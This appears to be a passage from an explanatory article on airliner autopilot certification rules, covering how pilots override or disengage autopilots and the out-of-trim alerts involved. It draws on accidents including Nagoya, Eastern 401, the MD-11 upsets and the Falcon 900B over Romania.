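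Modification 7187 did not apply in go-around mode, the mode that led to the Helsinki and Moscow incidents, on other Airbus models, and then to the Nagoya accident. Airbus also did little to tell airlines about the modification. It included the modification in a service bulletin in June 1989, but the bulletin did not explain it.

The NTSB instead put the boundary at 1,500 feet. It understood from the A300 pilots' operating manual that about 33 pounds of force, the same 15 kg, disengaged the autopilot above that height, and that no force on the column would do so below it in landing or go-around mode. It also reported that the autopilot of the A310 at Moscow disengaged as the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet. The Japanese account is probably the better guide to the A300-600, because it came two years later and describes the modification itself. The discrepancy does not matter for the Nagoya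 accident, because on either account no push could have disengaged the autopilots in go-around mode at the height where the crew engaged them, roughly 900 feet above the ground.

The June 1993 modification, which the Nagoya aircraft lacked, extended the force disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. Below that height, pilots still could not disconnect the autopilot by force. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs at that stage to refine the approach, and that if they fought the autopilot, the forces should not become very high before landing.

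The NTSB was not satisfied, because it thought a pilot pushing or pulling below 400 feet could still make the trim run away and drive the stabilizer to its limit before touchdown. The aircraft might then stall or land nose-down. The Nagoya recording supports the NTSB on the timing. The stabilizer took about 18 seconds to move from its normal approach setting to its nose-up limit, while an airliner on a standard three-degree descent at 140 knots takes about half a minute to come down from 400 feet. Airbus may still have been right that few pilots would push for that long.

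A French directive made the 1993 modification compulsory, but this modification let the disconnect work only above 400 feet. By July 1996 the DGAC had issued a companion directive with a further modification that let it work below that height too. According to the FAA (1995), the first American directive required the autopilot to disengage in go-around mode only above a certain altitude.

### Boeing and Douglas aircraft

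In the same letter, the NTSB compared the Airbus types with aircraft made by Boeing and Douglas, and found several ways in which a pilot could disconnect or stop their autopilots:

- a difference between the elevator positions commanded by the pilot and the autopilot
- force on the control column in pitch or roll
- moving the column in the opposite direction to the stabilizer, which worked cutout switches that interrupted the electrical trim command
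- using the stabilizer trim switch
- trimming the stabilizer by hand

The cutout switches protect the pilot in a different way from the others, by stopping the trim, so the stabilizer cannot run against the pilot even if the autopilot has not disengaged. The trim switch is useful because a pilot who feels a heavy column tends to trim the load away, and on these aircraft, unlike on the A300-600 in go-around mode, doing so would also switch the autopilot off.

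The NTSB added that the disconnects and warnings on Boeing and Douglas aircraft worked at every altitude, including in landing and go-around modes. Some of these aircraft also prevented the autopilot from trimming nose-up during a go-around. The NTSB concluded that the A300 and A310 differed significantly from other large airliners. However, it listed the two manufacturers' features together without specifying which aircraft had which, so the list is not evidence that any single type had them all.

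Such differences can mislead pilots who change aircraft. The captain at Nagoya had flown the Boeing 747-200 and 747-400. In its analysis, which the University of Bielefeld hosts in English, the commission could not choose between three possible reasons why he kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have believed that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode, or he may have thought from his time on the 747 that a pilot could override the autopilot by hand.

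The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered the differences between manufacturers a problem in themselves. It proposed that Japan study which autopilot functions should be standard across aircraft, including override and disconnect, and press for common specifications internationally. The 2006 rule did not establish common specifications. All new designs have to meet the same limits on hazards and transients, but a pilot moving from one to another may find that a different force disconnects the autopilot, or that force does not disconnect it at all.

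### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

An autopilot that disconnects too easily is also dangerous. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 descended into the Everglades near Miami while its crew were busy with a faulty indicator light. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people aboard, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later.

The crew had abandoned their approach because the green light for the nose wheel did not come on; both of its bulbs had burned out. They climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to find out whether the wheel was down.

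The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) explains how this autopilot responded to force. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, it held the aircraft's attitude, which the pilots could change with light pressure on the wheel. In command mode, it followed a selected heading, altitude or other target. A 15-pound force on the column released the selected pitch function, including altitude hold, and returned the pitch channel to the basic mode. The autopilot stayed on and its engagement lever did not move. The crew might get no disconnect warning. A light on the panel below the windscreen went out, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from a display in front of each pilot.

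Nearly five minutes before impact, the flight recorder registered a slight downward disturbance of 0.04 g. At that moment the captain was telling the second officer to go below the flight deck and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought he might have pressed on the column as he turned to speak and released altitude hold. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and nobody corrected the descent for 30 seconds.

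The autopilot was now holding an attitude and not an altitude, so a change in thrust would make the aircraft climb or descend. One or both pilots began reducing thrust 160 seconds before impact, probably to control speed. The reduced thrust and some slight nose-down movements of the controls started a descent that nobody noticed. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but no one mentioned it. An amber light should also have flashed, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not work below 2,500 feet. The first officer said "We did something to the altitude" seven seconds before the crash.

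The aircraft's two pitch computers also released altitude hold at different forces, 15 pounds for the captain's system and 20 for the first officer's. If the captain's system was flying the aircraft, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have released altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it as engaged. Lockheed had issued a service bulletin in July 1972 to lower the 20-pound setting to 15, but had not made it mandatory. The NTSB decided the mismatch was not critical because it believed the first officer had engaged his own system, in which case both displays would have been correct.

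That belief makes the accident a weaker argument for a heavier threshold. If the first officer's system was engaged and the captain did release altitude hold by accident, he must have applied more than 20 pounds without realising it. The FAA's later figure of 25 pounds is not much higher. The evidence for the accidental push is also indirect. The NTSB called it conceivable, and gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later account of the accident's lessons, says that the NTSB blamed "an inadvertent autopilot disconnection that went unnoticed". The NTSB did not blame a disconnection, and the autopilot never fully disconnected.

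The NTSB found that the crew did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering mode. Eastern had taught them about the mode but did not allow its pilots to use it in service, so they had little practical experience with it.

### The disengagement warning

At Miami, the release of altitude hold was dangerous because the crew did not know about it. Since 2006, § 25.1329 has required a visual and an aural warning to each pilot whenever the autopilot disengages, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The FAA wants the sound to continue until a pilot presses the disengagement button, re-engages the autopilot or silences it in some other acceptable way, which makes it much harder to miss than a half-second chime. The sound should last long enough for the crew to hear and recognise it, but not so long that they cannot talk to each other.

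In its 1999 policy statement, the FAA said the warning should sound whether or not the pilot meant to disengage the autopilot, because someone has to fly the aircraft at once. It also asked for flight manuals to tell pilots when force on the controls would disengage the autopilot. These measures make a low force threshold safer, because a pilot who disengages the autopilot by accident in cruise hears the warning and can take the controls, then switch the autopilot back on.

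They would not necessarily have helped Eastern's crew. The warning is compulsory when the autopilot disengages, but not when it drops one function and stays on. The rule requires only that the crew can see which mode is active, including when the system reverts to another. The FAA acknowledges in its circular that busy crews have sometimes missed such displays, and it advises manufacturers to add an alert where missing a mode change would be unsafe. A warning also cannot restore lost height. During an automatic landing in poor visibility, even a crew who hear it immediately may have only seconds to take over, which is a reason to require more force to disengage the autopilot during such landings.

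### Overriding automatic thrust

Pilots override automatic thrust by moving the thrust levers, and § 25.1329 requires this override to work. The FAA expects a pilot to be able to do this with one hand, which leaves the other free for the control wheel.

As with the autopilot, the manufacturer can choose what happens when a pilot overrides the automatic thrust. It may stay on if it does so safely, or it may disengage, provided that the crew get an adequate alert and are unlikely to disengage it by accident. The override should not cause an uncontrolled change in thrust or an abrupt change in pitch in either case. The alert for disengagement is a caution, which calls for the crew's immediate awareness and perhaps for action later. Autopilot disengagement gets a warning, one level higher, because nobody is flying the aircraft until a pilot takes over.

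Overriding the thrust does not cancel the autopilot's or flight director's command. The NTSB thought the first officer at Nagoya had probably disengaged automatic thrust, but the go-around command remained.

The FAA reports that pilots who change aircraft types have confused the quick-disengagement button on the thrust levers with the button that selects take-off or go-around, because manufacturers put the buttons in different places. A pilot who makes that mistake while trying to take control of the thrust selects a climb instead.

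## What may happen while a pilot fights an engaged autopilot

A force disconnect works only once a pilot pushes or pulls hard enough. Below that force, or on an aircraft without the feature, the pilot and the autopilot work the same controls against each other. The aircraft can go steadily out of trim while the pilot keeps pushing or pulling, as happened at Nagoya, and it can jolt when the autopilot releases the elevator. Section 25.1329 covers the trim problem in paragraph (l) and limits the jolt in paragraphs (d) and (e).

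### Force held below the threshold

An autopilot with a 25-pound disengagement threshold turns off when a pilot pushes or pulls the column that hard. If the pilot applies only 15 pounds, the autopilot stays on and corrects the change in flight path much as it would correct for a gust, and it may use the stabilizer for part of that correction. At Nagoya, the autopilot in go-around mode stayed on and worked against the first officer however hard he pushed.

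The FAA's circular interpreting paragraph (l) advises that the automatic trim should not run against a pilot's override if doing so would make the aircraft move unacceptably when the autopilot disengages. The pilot's force may be small, applied slowly and held for some time, and the pilot might not notice applying it.

The circular allows the autopilot to move the stabilizer a little against the pilot if the aircraft stays easy to control afterwards. It also accepts either a smooth autopilot disengagement or a design that blocks the trim change when a pilot uses the trim switch with the autopilot on. The second option seems to allow a thumb switch that has no effect while the autopilot is on, like the one at Nagoya. Such a switch would do much less harm if the automatic trim had stopped too.

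### How the stabilizer uses up the elevator

The Nagoya recording indicates how much time a pilot may have. The stabilizer moved 7° nose-up in about 18 seconds, or roughly 0.4° per second. The elevator was already 3.5° nose-down when the autopilots came on and reached 14.1° with the column against its forward stop, so the first officer had 10.6° of further nose-down travel available.

How much elevator a pilot needs to counter the stabilizer depends on how much stabilizer movement each degree of elevator can cancel. If each degree cancelled 0.45° (an illustrative figure, not one from Airbus or the accident report), cancelling 7° of stabilizer would take 7 ÷ 0.45, or about 16°, of elevator.

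| Time since the trim began to run | Stabilizer movement | Extra elevator needed | Elevator left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 0° | 10.6° |
| 6 s | 2.3° | 5.2° | 5.4° |
| 12 s | 4.7° | 10.4° | 0.2° |
| 18 s | 7.0° | 15.6° | None; 5.0° short |

On these assumptions, the pilot runs out of elevator after about 12 seconds, and the nose then rises even with the column fully forward. This would happen even if the elevator were somewhat more effective, unless one degree of elevator could cancel about two-thirds of a degree of stabilizer. A slower trim motor would only delay the problem, and the FAA also wants automatic trim to run fast enough that the elevator doesn't need large deflections in ordinary flight. Stopping the trim while the pilot applies force avoids the need for a slower motor.

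The real aircraft did better than the example for a while. When the stabilizer reached its limit, the elevator was only 8.5° nose-down and the nose was slightly lower than before. The example leaves out thrust. The first officer had reduced it, which helped lower the nose until alpha floor raised the thrust again.

### How large a jolt the rule allows

While a pilot pulls against an engaged autopilot, the elevator's position depends on both. If the autopilot suddenly stops resisting, the pilot is still pulling just as hard, so the elevator moves further than the pilot intended and the aircraft jolts. Any opposing trim adds to the jolt or reduces it, depending on the direction.

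Whether the rule permits only a minor transient or a significant one depends on the conditions, for which the FAA gives examples.

| Conditions | Examples | Largest transient allowed at disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant failures; light to moderate wind, gusts and turbulence; most icing | Minor |
| Rare normal | Severe turbulence, windshear, large gusts, ice that builds up unevenly or from large drops | Significant |
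| Non-normal | Engine failure, serious fuel imbalance, loss of hydraulic systems | Significant |

The allowance is larger in bad conditions partly because the autopilot may already be holding a large correction. With an engine out or more ice on one wing than the other, the autopilot may be near the limit of its authority, and no design can remove that load when the pilot takes over.

A minor transient must require only actions well within the crew's abilities. Under the FAA's advice for normal conditions, which is stricter than the law, disengagement should cause no perceptible transient and no out-of-trim force inconsistent with the aircraft's manoeuvre.

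Recovery from a significant transient must not involve accelerations or attitudes that could further endanger the occupants, whether or not they are strapped in. The control forces must also stay within the limits in § 25.143, the general rule on controllability. For a conventional control wheel, the pitch limits are 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, 50 pounds for a short time with one hand, and 10 pounds for a force the pilot has to hold for a long time.

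### How quickly a pilot is supposed to react

Section 25.1329 also says that an autopilot failure must not cause a hazardous deviation, provided the pilot starts correcting it within a reasonable time. For tests of such failures, the FAA divides that time into recognition and reaction. Recognition should normally take at least one second, and a manufacturer must justify assuming less. The test pilot then waits another three seconds before acting in climb, cruise or descent, and another second on approach or while manoeuvring. There is no extra wait below about 80 feet on landing. The minimum total is therefore about four seconds in cruise and two on approach.

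A pilot's response time is counted from when the pilot recognizes the failure, which can be late if the failure is slow. The FAA accepts that an aircraft in cruise may turn gently off course for a long time before anyone notices. For a sudden failure, it does not let manufacturers count movement of the column or wheel alone as the cue. This is in tension with the French investigators' view that the Nagoya crew should have recognized from the heavy column that their aircraft was out of trim.

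These delays are poorly suited to overrides. At the Nagoya rate, two seconds of trim moves the stabilizer by 0.8°, which a pilot could cancel with less than 2° of elevator in the example above. A crew who recognised the problem that quickly would have had little to correct. But pilots who are overriding an autopilot think they are already correcting the problem, so they may not look for another one. The circular sets no recognition time for overrides and relies partly on an alert to help pilots recognise the problem.

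The assumption can also fail because it covers only late responses. A pilot who is already pulling on the column when the autopilot disengages may respond too quickly and too strongly. In four upsets between 1996 and 1999, investigators found that a pilot had pulled on the column with the autopilot engaged, though a pilots' union disputes one of the findings.

### Two MD-11 upsets

On 13 July 1996, American Airlines Flight 107, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 flying from London to New York, was descending to 24,000 feet near Rhode Island. About 1,000 feet above that altitude, the captain worried that the aircraft would not level off and told the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned the autopilot's pitch wheel seven times. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), each movement cancelled the levelling-off, which could resume only after the wheel had been still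 for two seconds. The crew were therefore preventing the levelling-off they wanted. Neither they nor the airline's training staff knew about the delay.

The captain pulled on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g, more than twice the normal load, and then oscillated. One passenger was seriously injured, and three other people had minor injuries. The NTSB does not say how hard he pulled.

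Japan Airlines Flight 706, another MD-11, was descending towards Nagoya on 8 June 1997 when its speed began to rise towards the permitted maximum. According to the NTSB, the captain pulled on the control column with the autopilot on. The autopilot disconnected when the force reached about 50 pounds, and the aircraft responded abruptly to the force that had built up. The load swung between +2.78 g and −0.5 g. Four people suffered serious injuries and nine suffered minor ones. One of the seriously injured, a flight attendant, died 20 months later, which was too late for the accident to be counted as fatal in international statistics.

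The monitor that disconnected the autopilot compared the elevator's actual position with its commanded position, instead of sensing force on the controls. It tripped only after the pilot had moved the elevator far from the commanded position, so it was bound to disconnect the autopilot at a bad moment.

The captain's union, ALPA Japan, rejects this account. Its *Japan Airlines 706 Accident Investigation Report* puts the recorded force at about 10 pounds, with a momentary peak of 21. The captain denied pulling against the autopilot. The union's *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014) proposes instead that turbulence overloaded the flight control computer just as the captain extended the speed brakes, which tend to raise the nose. The union also says that the nose began to rise sharply about three seconds before the autopilot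 disconnected, and that no pilot could have produced five such regular oscillations, one every three seconds.

Its figures for the force should be taken seriously, because the Japan Transport Safety Board lists force on the captain's column among the recorded data in the appendices to the official report, whereas the NTSB wrote its letter before that report came out. The aircraft's fault memory recorded that the elevator failed to follow the computer's command, but either a pull on the column or a computer fault could cause that. The argument about the oscillations is weaker, since a Falcon crew produced ten of them at even shorter intervals two years later. If the union is right about the cause, Flight 706 was not an override accident, but the American Airlines upset would still support the case for the rule.

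The manufacturer held that pilots should never touch the controls with the autopilot engaged. Yet before the American Airlines upset, the only such warning the NTSB found in the MD-11 crew manual was in a section on severe turbulence and heavy rain. In December 1997 Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, extended the warning to all flight. The NTSB wanted every MD-11 pilot to see it, but did not think a warning was enough. It called the autopilot's design "not acceptable" and noted that some other airliners had autopilots that disconnected whenever a pilot applied force above a set level.

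The board asked the FAA to have the MD-11 modified and the autopilots of all other airliners reviewed. For future aircraft, it asked in Recommendation A-99-43 that new autopilots "be designed to prevent upsets when manual inputs to the flight controls are made". The 2006 rule meets most of this recommendation. In normal conditions it permits only a minor transient, and the American Airlines upset would have been hard to call minor. With an engine out, however, the rule would allow a disturbance that injured people if it met the other limits on a significant transient.

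### The Falcon 900B over Romania

The deadliest of these upsets happened on 14 September 1999 aboard an Olympic Airways Dassault Falcon 900B carrying a Greek government delegation from Athens to Bucharest. It killed seven of the ten passengers. Gilbert's *Autopilot Safety Fears Prompt Airworthiness Rewrite* notes that Greece's deputy foreign minister was among them. The aircraft landed safely with its structure almost undamaged.

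On the Falcon 900B, springs make the control column resist the pilot's hand, and a device called the Arthur unit stiffens them as speed rises. A warning light came on during the climb. The captain checked the column, judged its feel normal and carried on. The same light had come on during earlier flights, and ground engineers had told the crew not to worry about it. The *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate, 2000) concluded that the unit had failed in its low-speed position, which left the column far too light for the 332 knots at which the aircraft later descended.

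The inspectorate reconstructed the likely sequence from the flight recorder and the memory of the two autopilot computers:

1. The autopilot was about to level off at 15,000 feet when the crew, newly cleared to 5,000 feet, selected the lower altitude. It switched to holding its pitch and kept descending.
2. The captain, who was telling the flight attendant how long remained until landing, pulled gently on the column, probably to help the aircraft level off.
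3. The autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-down against him. The column grew heavier, so he pulled harder.
4. After three or four seconds, a monitor found the elevator motor turning too fast and disengaged the first autopilot computer. The second took about 0.2 seconds to take over.
5. In that gap the force he felt on the column dropped by about 10 decanewtons (22 pounds), and he pulled the column back quickly. He then pushed against the second computer, which disengaged as well.

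The Falcon went through ten pitch oscillations in 24 seconds, with loads between +4.7 g and −3.26 g. The passengers who died had not fastened their seat belts. The airline's procedure was to switch on the seat-belt sign five minutes before landing, although the aircraft's manual called for it from the start of the descent.

The stabilizer moved about 0.4° in this accident before the autopilot disengaged, compared with 7° at Nagoya, so a designer who looked only for a badly out-of-trim aircraft could have missed the danger. The sudden change of force and the light column mattered more than the stabilizer's movement. Romania's Civil Aviation Inspectorate calculated that with a working Arthur unit, the same effort would have moved the elevator about a quarter as far.

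The first oscillation took 1.5 seconds, less than half the delay that failure tests allow before a pilot in descent acts. The captain was responding to each swing, and his inputs kept the motion going, which engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation. The rule defines a transient as a disturbance that the pilot's inputs do not explain, so read literally it covers the first jolt but not the later swings, which did most of the harm. An official can still reject such a design, because handling a jolt that provokes this response is not well within a crew's capabilities.

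The inspectorate listed the override as one of four causes, alongside the poor assessment of the feel fault, the captain's control inputs and the unfastened belts. It also found that the autopilot's logic allowed the stabilizer to trim unfavourably during an override. The captain had flown 2,213 hours on the Boeing 737-400 and 270 on the Falcon. On the 737, pressure on the wheel changes the autopilot's mode and steers the aircraft through it, so a habit from the 737 may have misled him in the Falcon. The inspectorate asked the American and European authorities to require "safe and transient free disengagement", a stricter standard than the one they adopted, which allows a minor transient.

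Less than a month later, on 9 October 1999, the co-pilot of an American-operated Falcon 900B pulled back to level off from a descent with the autopilot on. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft oscillated between +3.3 g and −1.2 g. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999* gives the NTSB's probable cause as the co-pilot's improper use of the autopilot, although neither the autopilot's manual nor the aircraft's explicitly warned against overriding it. The NTSB had blamed the MD-11's design for much the same sequence in that aircraft. Dassault reminded Falcon crews that October not to override the autopilot by hand. Gilbert counts the Romanian accident among the reasons for the 2006 rule, and EASA (2013) cited it in a safety bulletin.

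### Testing an override

A manufacturer has to show in flight how its autopilot responds when a pilot opposes it. The FAA's circular describes several tests:

- **Increasingly abrupt force.** The test pilot pushes or pulls in each axis in which force should disengage the autopilot, then repeats the test with the force building up faster each time. The assessment covers the moment the pilot applies the force and the moment the pilot removes it, and takes account of speed and altitude.
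- **Slow, light force.** The pilot holds a pitch force too small to disengage the autopilot, while the team checks that the automatic trim does not create a hazard.
- **A long override.** If the autopilot is designed to stay on, the pilot opposes it for an extended period and then presses the disengage button. The team assesses the jolt and whether any alert came in time.
- **Several autopilots at once.** Some aircraft engage more than one for landing, which can raise the force needed to override them, so the manufacturer tests that case too.
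- **Thrust.** The pilot moves the thrust levers against the automatic thrust with one hand while flying with the other, then lets go of the levers.

The long override most closely resembles the Nagoya accident, and the test with slow, light force would probably have revealed the Falcon's opposing trim. Manufacturers can use simulators to test some failures, as well as conditions too dangerous to seek out in flight, such as severe windshear. The simulator has to reproduce the feel of the controls and the aircraft's response accurately enough for the FAA to accept the results.

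Whether an aircraft complies depends largely on the judgement of test pilots and certification officials. The circular does not define how long an "extended period" is, and a ten-second test at Nagoya would have ended before the stabilizer reached its limit. The definition of a minor transient does not include a figure for acceleration. However, when manufacturers work out how much height an aircraft loses after an autopilot failure on approach, the FAA says the recovery should add no more than about 0.5 g. The American Airlines upset added 1.3 g. The agency also admits that sorting conditions into normal and rare will always be partly subjective, and the same gust can affect two aircraft very differently.

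The override tests also assume an aircraft without faults, since the circular deals with failures separately. On the Falcon, the feel unit had failed and a pilot was overriding the autopilot, a combination that the manufacturer's safety assessment would have to cover. Dassault had flown the aircraft with the feel warning on during its original certification, with the authority's pilots taking part. According to Romania's Civil Aviation Inspectorate, the flights showed no risk of lasting oscillations, because the motion died away as soon as the pilot let go of the controls.

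## Warning the crew that the aircraft is out of trim

An aircraft can go out of trim without anyone touching the controls. An engaged autopilot corrects for ice on a wing, an uneven fuel load, a failed engine or a badly set stabilizer, and the aircraft flies steadily while the correction grows. If the autopilot then disengages, the correction stops and the pilots have to make it themselves. The FAA therefore wants crews to get an alert before the autopilot disengages, an idea it calls "bark before bite".

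### How a working autopilot hides the problem

Suppose the left wing tank empties faster than the right one. The right wing becomes heavier, and the autopilot keeps the wings level by commanding a roll to the left. A pilot flying by hand would have to hold the wheel further over as the imbalance grew. With the autopilot on, the crew see level wings and a steady heading. This can continue until the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, the most control movement it can command. If it then disconnects, the crew may feel the full effect of the imbalance within a fraction of a second, even if it took 20 minutes to build up.

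Ice is more dangerous because it also changes how the aircraft flies. The FAA's 1999 draft policy described how ice gradually makes the controls less effective at low speed, which a pilot flying by hand could feel. When the autopilot runs out of authority and disengages, the crew take over an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and aerodynamically worse than when they last flew it by hand.

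The autopilot can also hide uneven thrust from the crew. If an engine fails or a thrust lever jams while automatic thrust is on, the autopilot may hold the aircraft straight with roll and possibly rudder, so the FAA advises manufacturers to consider an alert for this case.

In pitch, the autopilot normally transfers a sustained load to the stabilizer. If the automatic trim fails, the elevator has to carry that load. A Boeing 737-300 had such a failure while climbing to 27,000 feet over England. According to *Boeing 737-377, G-CELA, 7 July 2006*, a summary from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a tripped circuit breaker had cut off the autopilot's trim actuator, and the aircraft failed to level off at the selected altitude. The commander disconnected the autopilot, had difficulty controlling the pitch and declared an emergency before landing safely at Stansted. An out-of-trim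 stabilizer would explain the difficulty, but the AAIB found no malfunction that accounted for it.

The FAA accepts that the autopilot can help crews considerably in severe weather or after a failure, so they should not necessarily switch it off whenever conditions deteriorate. The FAA asks designers to deal with the risk that the autopilot will mask the condition or delay the crew's response.

### What the A300 crew could hear and see

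At Nagoya the stabilizer moved because a pilot was opposing the autopilot, but the crew had the same difficulty knowing its position. The autopilot trimmed without the "whooler" sound that accompanies trimming by hand, and no light warned that the aircraft was out of trim. The clearest cue was the heavy control column, but the first officer may have thought this was just the force needed to lower the nose.

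The NTSB found that Boeing and Douglas aircraft often gave crews more warning, including a master caution light, a message on the engine and alerting display, a horn for stabilizer motion, and a trim wheel that pilots could see and hear turning. Only the A300 and A310 seemed to lack any stabilizer-motion warning. In Recommendation A-94-166, the board asked the FAA to require an alert on both types whenever the stabilizer moved, whether a pilot or the autopilot had commanded the movement.

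A stabilizer motion alert would have started within seconds of the autopilots' engagement at Nagoya, while the crew still had plenty of elevator left. But it would have stopped at 20:14:37, when the stabilizer reached its limit. The stabilizer stayed there, as far out of position as it could go, for the next 12 seconds, until the crew disengaged the autopilots. A motion alert also sounds during ordinary trimming, so pilots have to judge whether each movement is wrong.

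An alert based on the aircraft's state would have continued through those 12 seconds. It could also have helped the A310 crew at Moscow in 1991. The NTSB reported that after the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft pitched up twice more because the crew did not know the stabilizer's position.

The French and American orders on the Airbus types dealt with the board's other request, that force on the column should disengage the autopilot. For new aircraft, the guidance on complying with the 2006 rule calls for an alert that the aircraft is out of trim. The rule does not require an alert that the stabilizer is moving.

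### What should set off the alert

The FAA listed possible triggers in its 1999 draft, and the list in the FAA circular of 2014 is shorter.

| Condition | 1999 draft policy | 2014 circular |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot near the limit of its authority | Listed | Covered by sustained roll and pitch commands |
| Aircraft out of trim | Listed | Covered by the same two triggers |
| Excessive trim rate | Listed | Not listed |
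| Bank or pitch beyond the autopilot's normal limits | Listed | Listed |
| Speed too high for the autopilot | Listed | Separate speed-protection alert |
| Speed too low | Listed, between 1.07 and 1.2 times the stalling speed | Separate speed-protection alert |

A sustained roll command is a sign of uneven ice, fuel or thrust. A sustained pitch command can mean that the automatic trim has stopped working. These triggers measure how much the autopilot is correcting, so they can warn the crew while the aircraft is still flying normally, whatever the cause. The crew then have to find the cause themselves, unless the manufacturer provides separate alerts.

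The bank and pitch trigger activates later, once the aircraft has exceeded the angles that most autopilots will command. It can detect an autopilot failure that rolls the aircraft too slowly for anyone to feel, as in the 1991 incident in which an aircraft lost 10,000 feet.

The FAA does not specify how long a command must last to count as sustained, or how much authority the autopilot may use before the alert. Those choices largely determine how much time the crew get. At the Nagoya trim rate, the stabilizer would have moved 2° before an alert set for five seconds, and 6° of its eventual 7° before one set for 15 seconds. Pitch stayed below 11° until after the captain took over, so a pitch limit would probably not have produced a useful warning. The autopilots' continuing climb command would have been a better trigger.

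### What the crew should do when it sounds

According to the 2004 proposal in the Federal Register, the crew are expected to respond to the alert by grasping the controls firmly, then disconnecting the autopilot by hand and retrimming as necessary. A pilot who is already holding the controls when the autopilot disengages can anticipate and counter the jolt.

The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay on until the crew are ready. If a designer wants it to disengage automatically when the aircraft is badly out of trim, the alert should come early enough for the crew to recognise the problem and disengage the autopilot themselves first. The 1999 draft set a similar limit, with the alert to come before an automatic disconnection, an unsafe attitude or a stall warning.

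This is consistent with the advice that a firm push should disengage the autopilot, because a pilot who pushes firmly is already holding the controls and trying to take over, while a crew watching the autopilot deal with ice may have their hands in their laps. Both concerns apply when a pilot has pushed lightly for some time, the stabilizer has moved the other way, and a harder push then disengages the autopilot. The designer has to stop the trim from running during the light push or warn the crew before the harder one.

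The last step, retrimming, matters as much as the disconnection. The Nagoya crew were holding the controls and disconnected the autopilots, although late. The captain then trimmed only in short bursts. An alert that the aircraft was out of trim would have given him a reason to keep holding the trim switch.

### What designers gain from the alert

A manufacturer that provides such an alert gets an easier test, because it need not apply any of the delays for pilot recognition and reaction. The Federal Register explains that, without an alert, officials should judge the jolt at disengagement assuming the pilot's hands are off the controls. The test then includes those delays, which are about four seconds in cruise and two on approach.

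The difference can decide whether a design passes. Take an aircraft that rolls at a steady 10° per second when its autopilot lets go (an illustrative rate):

- In cruise without an alert, it reaches 40° of bank before the test pilot may act.
- On approach without an alert, it reaches 20°.
- With an alert, the pilot may act as soon as the roll begins.

The aircraft and its trim are the same in all three cases. Without the alert, the manufacturer might have to limit how much correction the autopilot could hold, or add automatic trim in roll. The alert is probably cheaper, since the FAA expected alerts to add almost nothing to the cost of building each aircraft.

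Replacing the assumption that pilots are slow to respond with the assumption that they are ready is reasonable if the crew notice the alert and respond as the procedure assumes. A warning can make pilots more alert, but it doesn't give them more strength to control an out-of-trim aircraft, so the rule's limits on control forces still apply.

The FAA asks manufacturers to assess both the out-of-trim indication and the aircraft's response when the autopilot disengages. In its guidance on testing autopilot failures, it also accepts an alert as the pilot's means of recognising the problem. Tests with pilots who expect an alert can show that the procedure works, but they are poor evidence of how often an airline crew would miss the alert.

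### Comair Flight 3272

The crash of Comair Flight 3272 on 9 January 1997 is the accident that best fits the original idea of the alert. The Embraer EMB-120 turboprop was slowing and turning on its way into Detroit, with the autopilot on, when ice on its wings led it to roll out of control. The autopilot disengaged only after the bank became steep. The aircraft crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people aboard.

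The NTSB responded with Recommendation A-98-098, which called for an audible warning at the autopilot's bank and pitch limits. As reprinted in the Federal Register, the recommendation covered both existing and new airliners. The FAA included the same trigger in its circular, but as something for designers of new systems to consider.

At Monroe, a warning at the bank limit would have alerted the crew before the autopilot disengaged that it was losing control of the aircraft. A warning based on a sustained roll command could have come sooner if the ice had made the autopilot work noticeably harder before the roll began. Otherwise, the crew would have had to respond in the time between the bank limit and the loss of control.

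The standard procedure would also not have been enough. An iced aircraft near its stalling speed needs more speed or a lower nose, and retrimming alone provides neither. The FAA allowed for this in 1999 by including a change of thrust among the possible responses.

For new designs, the FAA wants manufacturers to test the autopilot with artificial ice shapes fitted to the aircraft or in natural icing. If the autopilot needs large control inputs, the manufacturer must examine whether the crew get an adequate indication and how the aircraft responds when the autopilot disconnects. The autopilot must also perform adequately while a de-icing system sheds the ice. These tests do not have to cover every weight and balance, unless the ice makes a significant difference or the performance looks marginal.

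According to the Federal Register, a manufacturer putting a new autopilot into an existing type may not need more flight tests if it can show that the type has had no autopilot-related accidents or incidents in icing. In 1996, the Human Factors Team rejected much the same argument from a clean record. The exception is easier to defend when the record covers incidents as well as accidents, but a hidden build-up of ice that ends without the autopilot disengaging may never be reported.

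### Bournemouth, September 2007

An autopilot can create a trim problem even while the aircraft is in trim. This happened on a Thomsonfly Boeing 737-300 carrying 132 passengers and five crew from Faro, as it approached Bournemouth in cloud on the night of 23 September 2007. The AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-3Q8, registration G-THOF* (2009) reconstructs the flight from recorded data and interviews.

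The automatic thrust had reduced the engines to idle to slow the aircraft. It then disengaged, probably because of an internal fault, and neither pilot noticed that the engines were staying at idle. The autopilot kept following the descent path by raising the nose, and it trimmed the stabilizer nose-up as the speed fell. For a while the loss of speed looked normal, because the pilots expected the aircraft to slow down.

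The crew meant to fly the final approach at 135 knots. The commander saw that the speed was 125 knots and took control. By the time the thrust levers moved forward, the speed was 110 knots, and the stall warning followed within 1.5 seconds. By then, the automatic trim had set the stabilizer to 4.9° nose-up.

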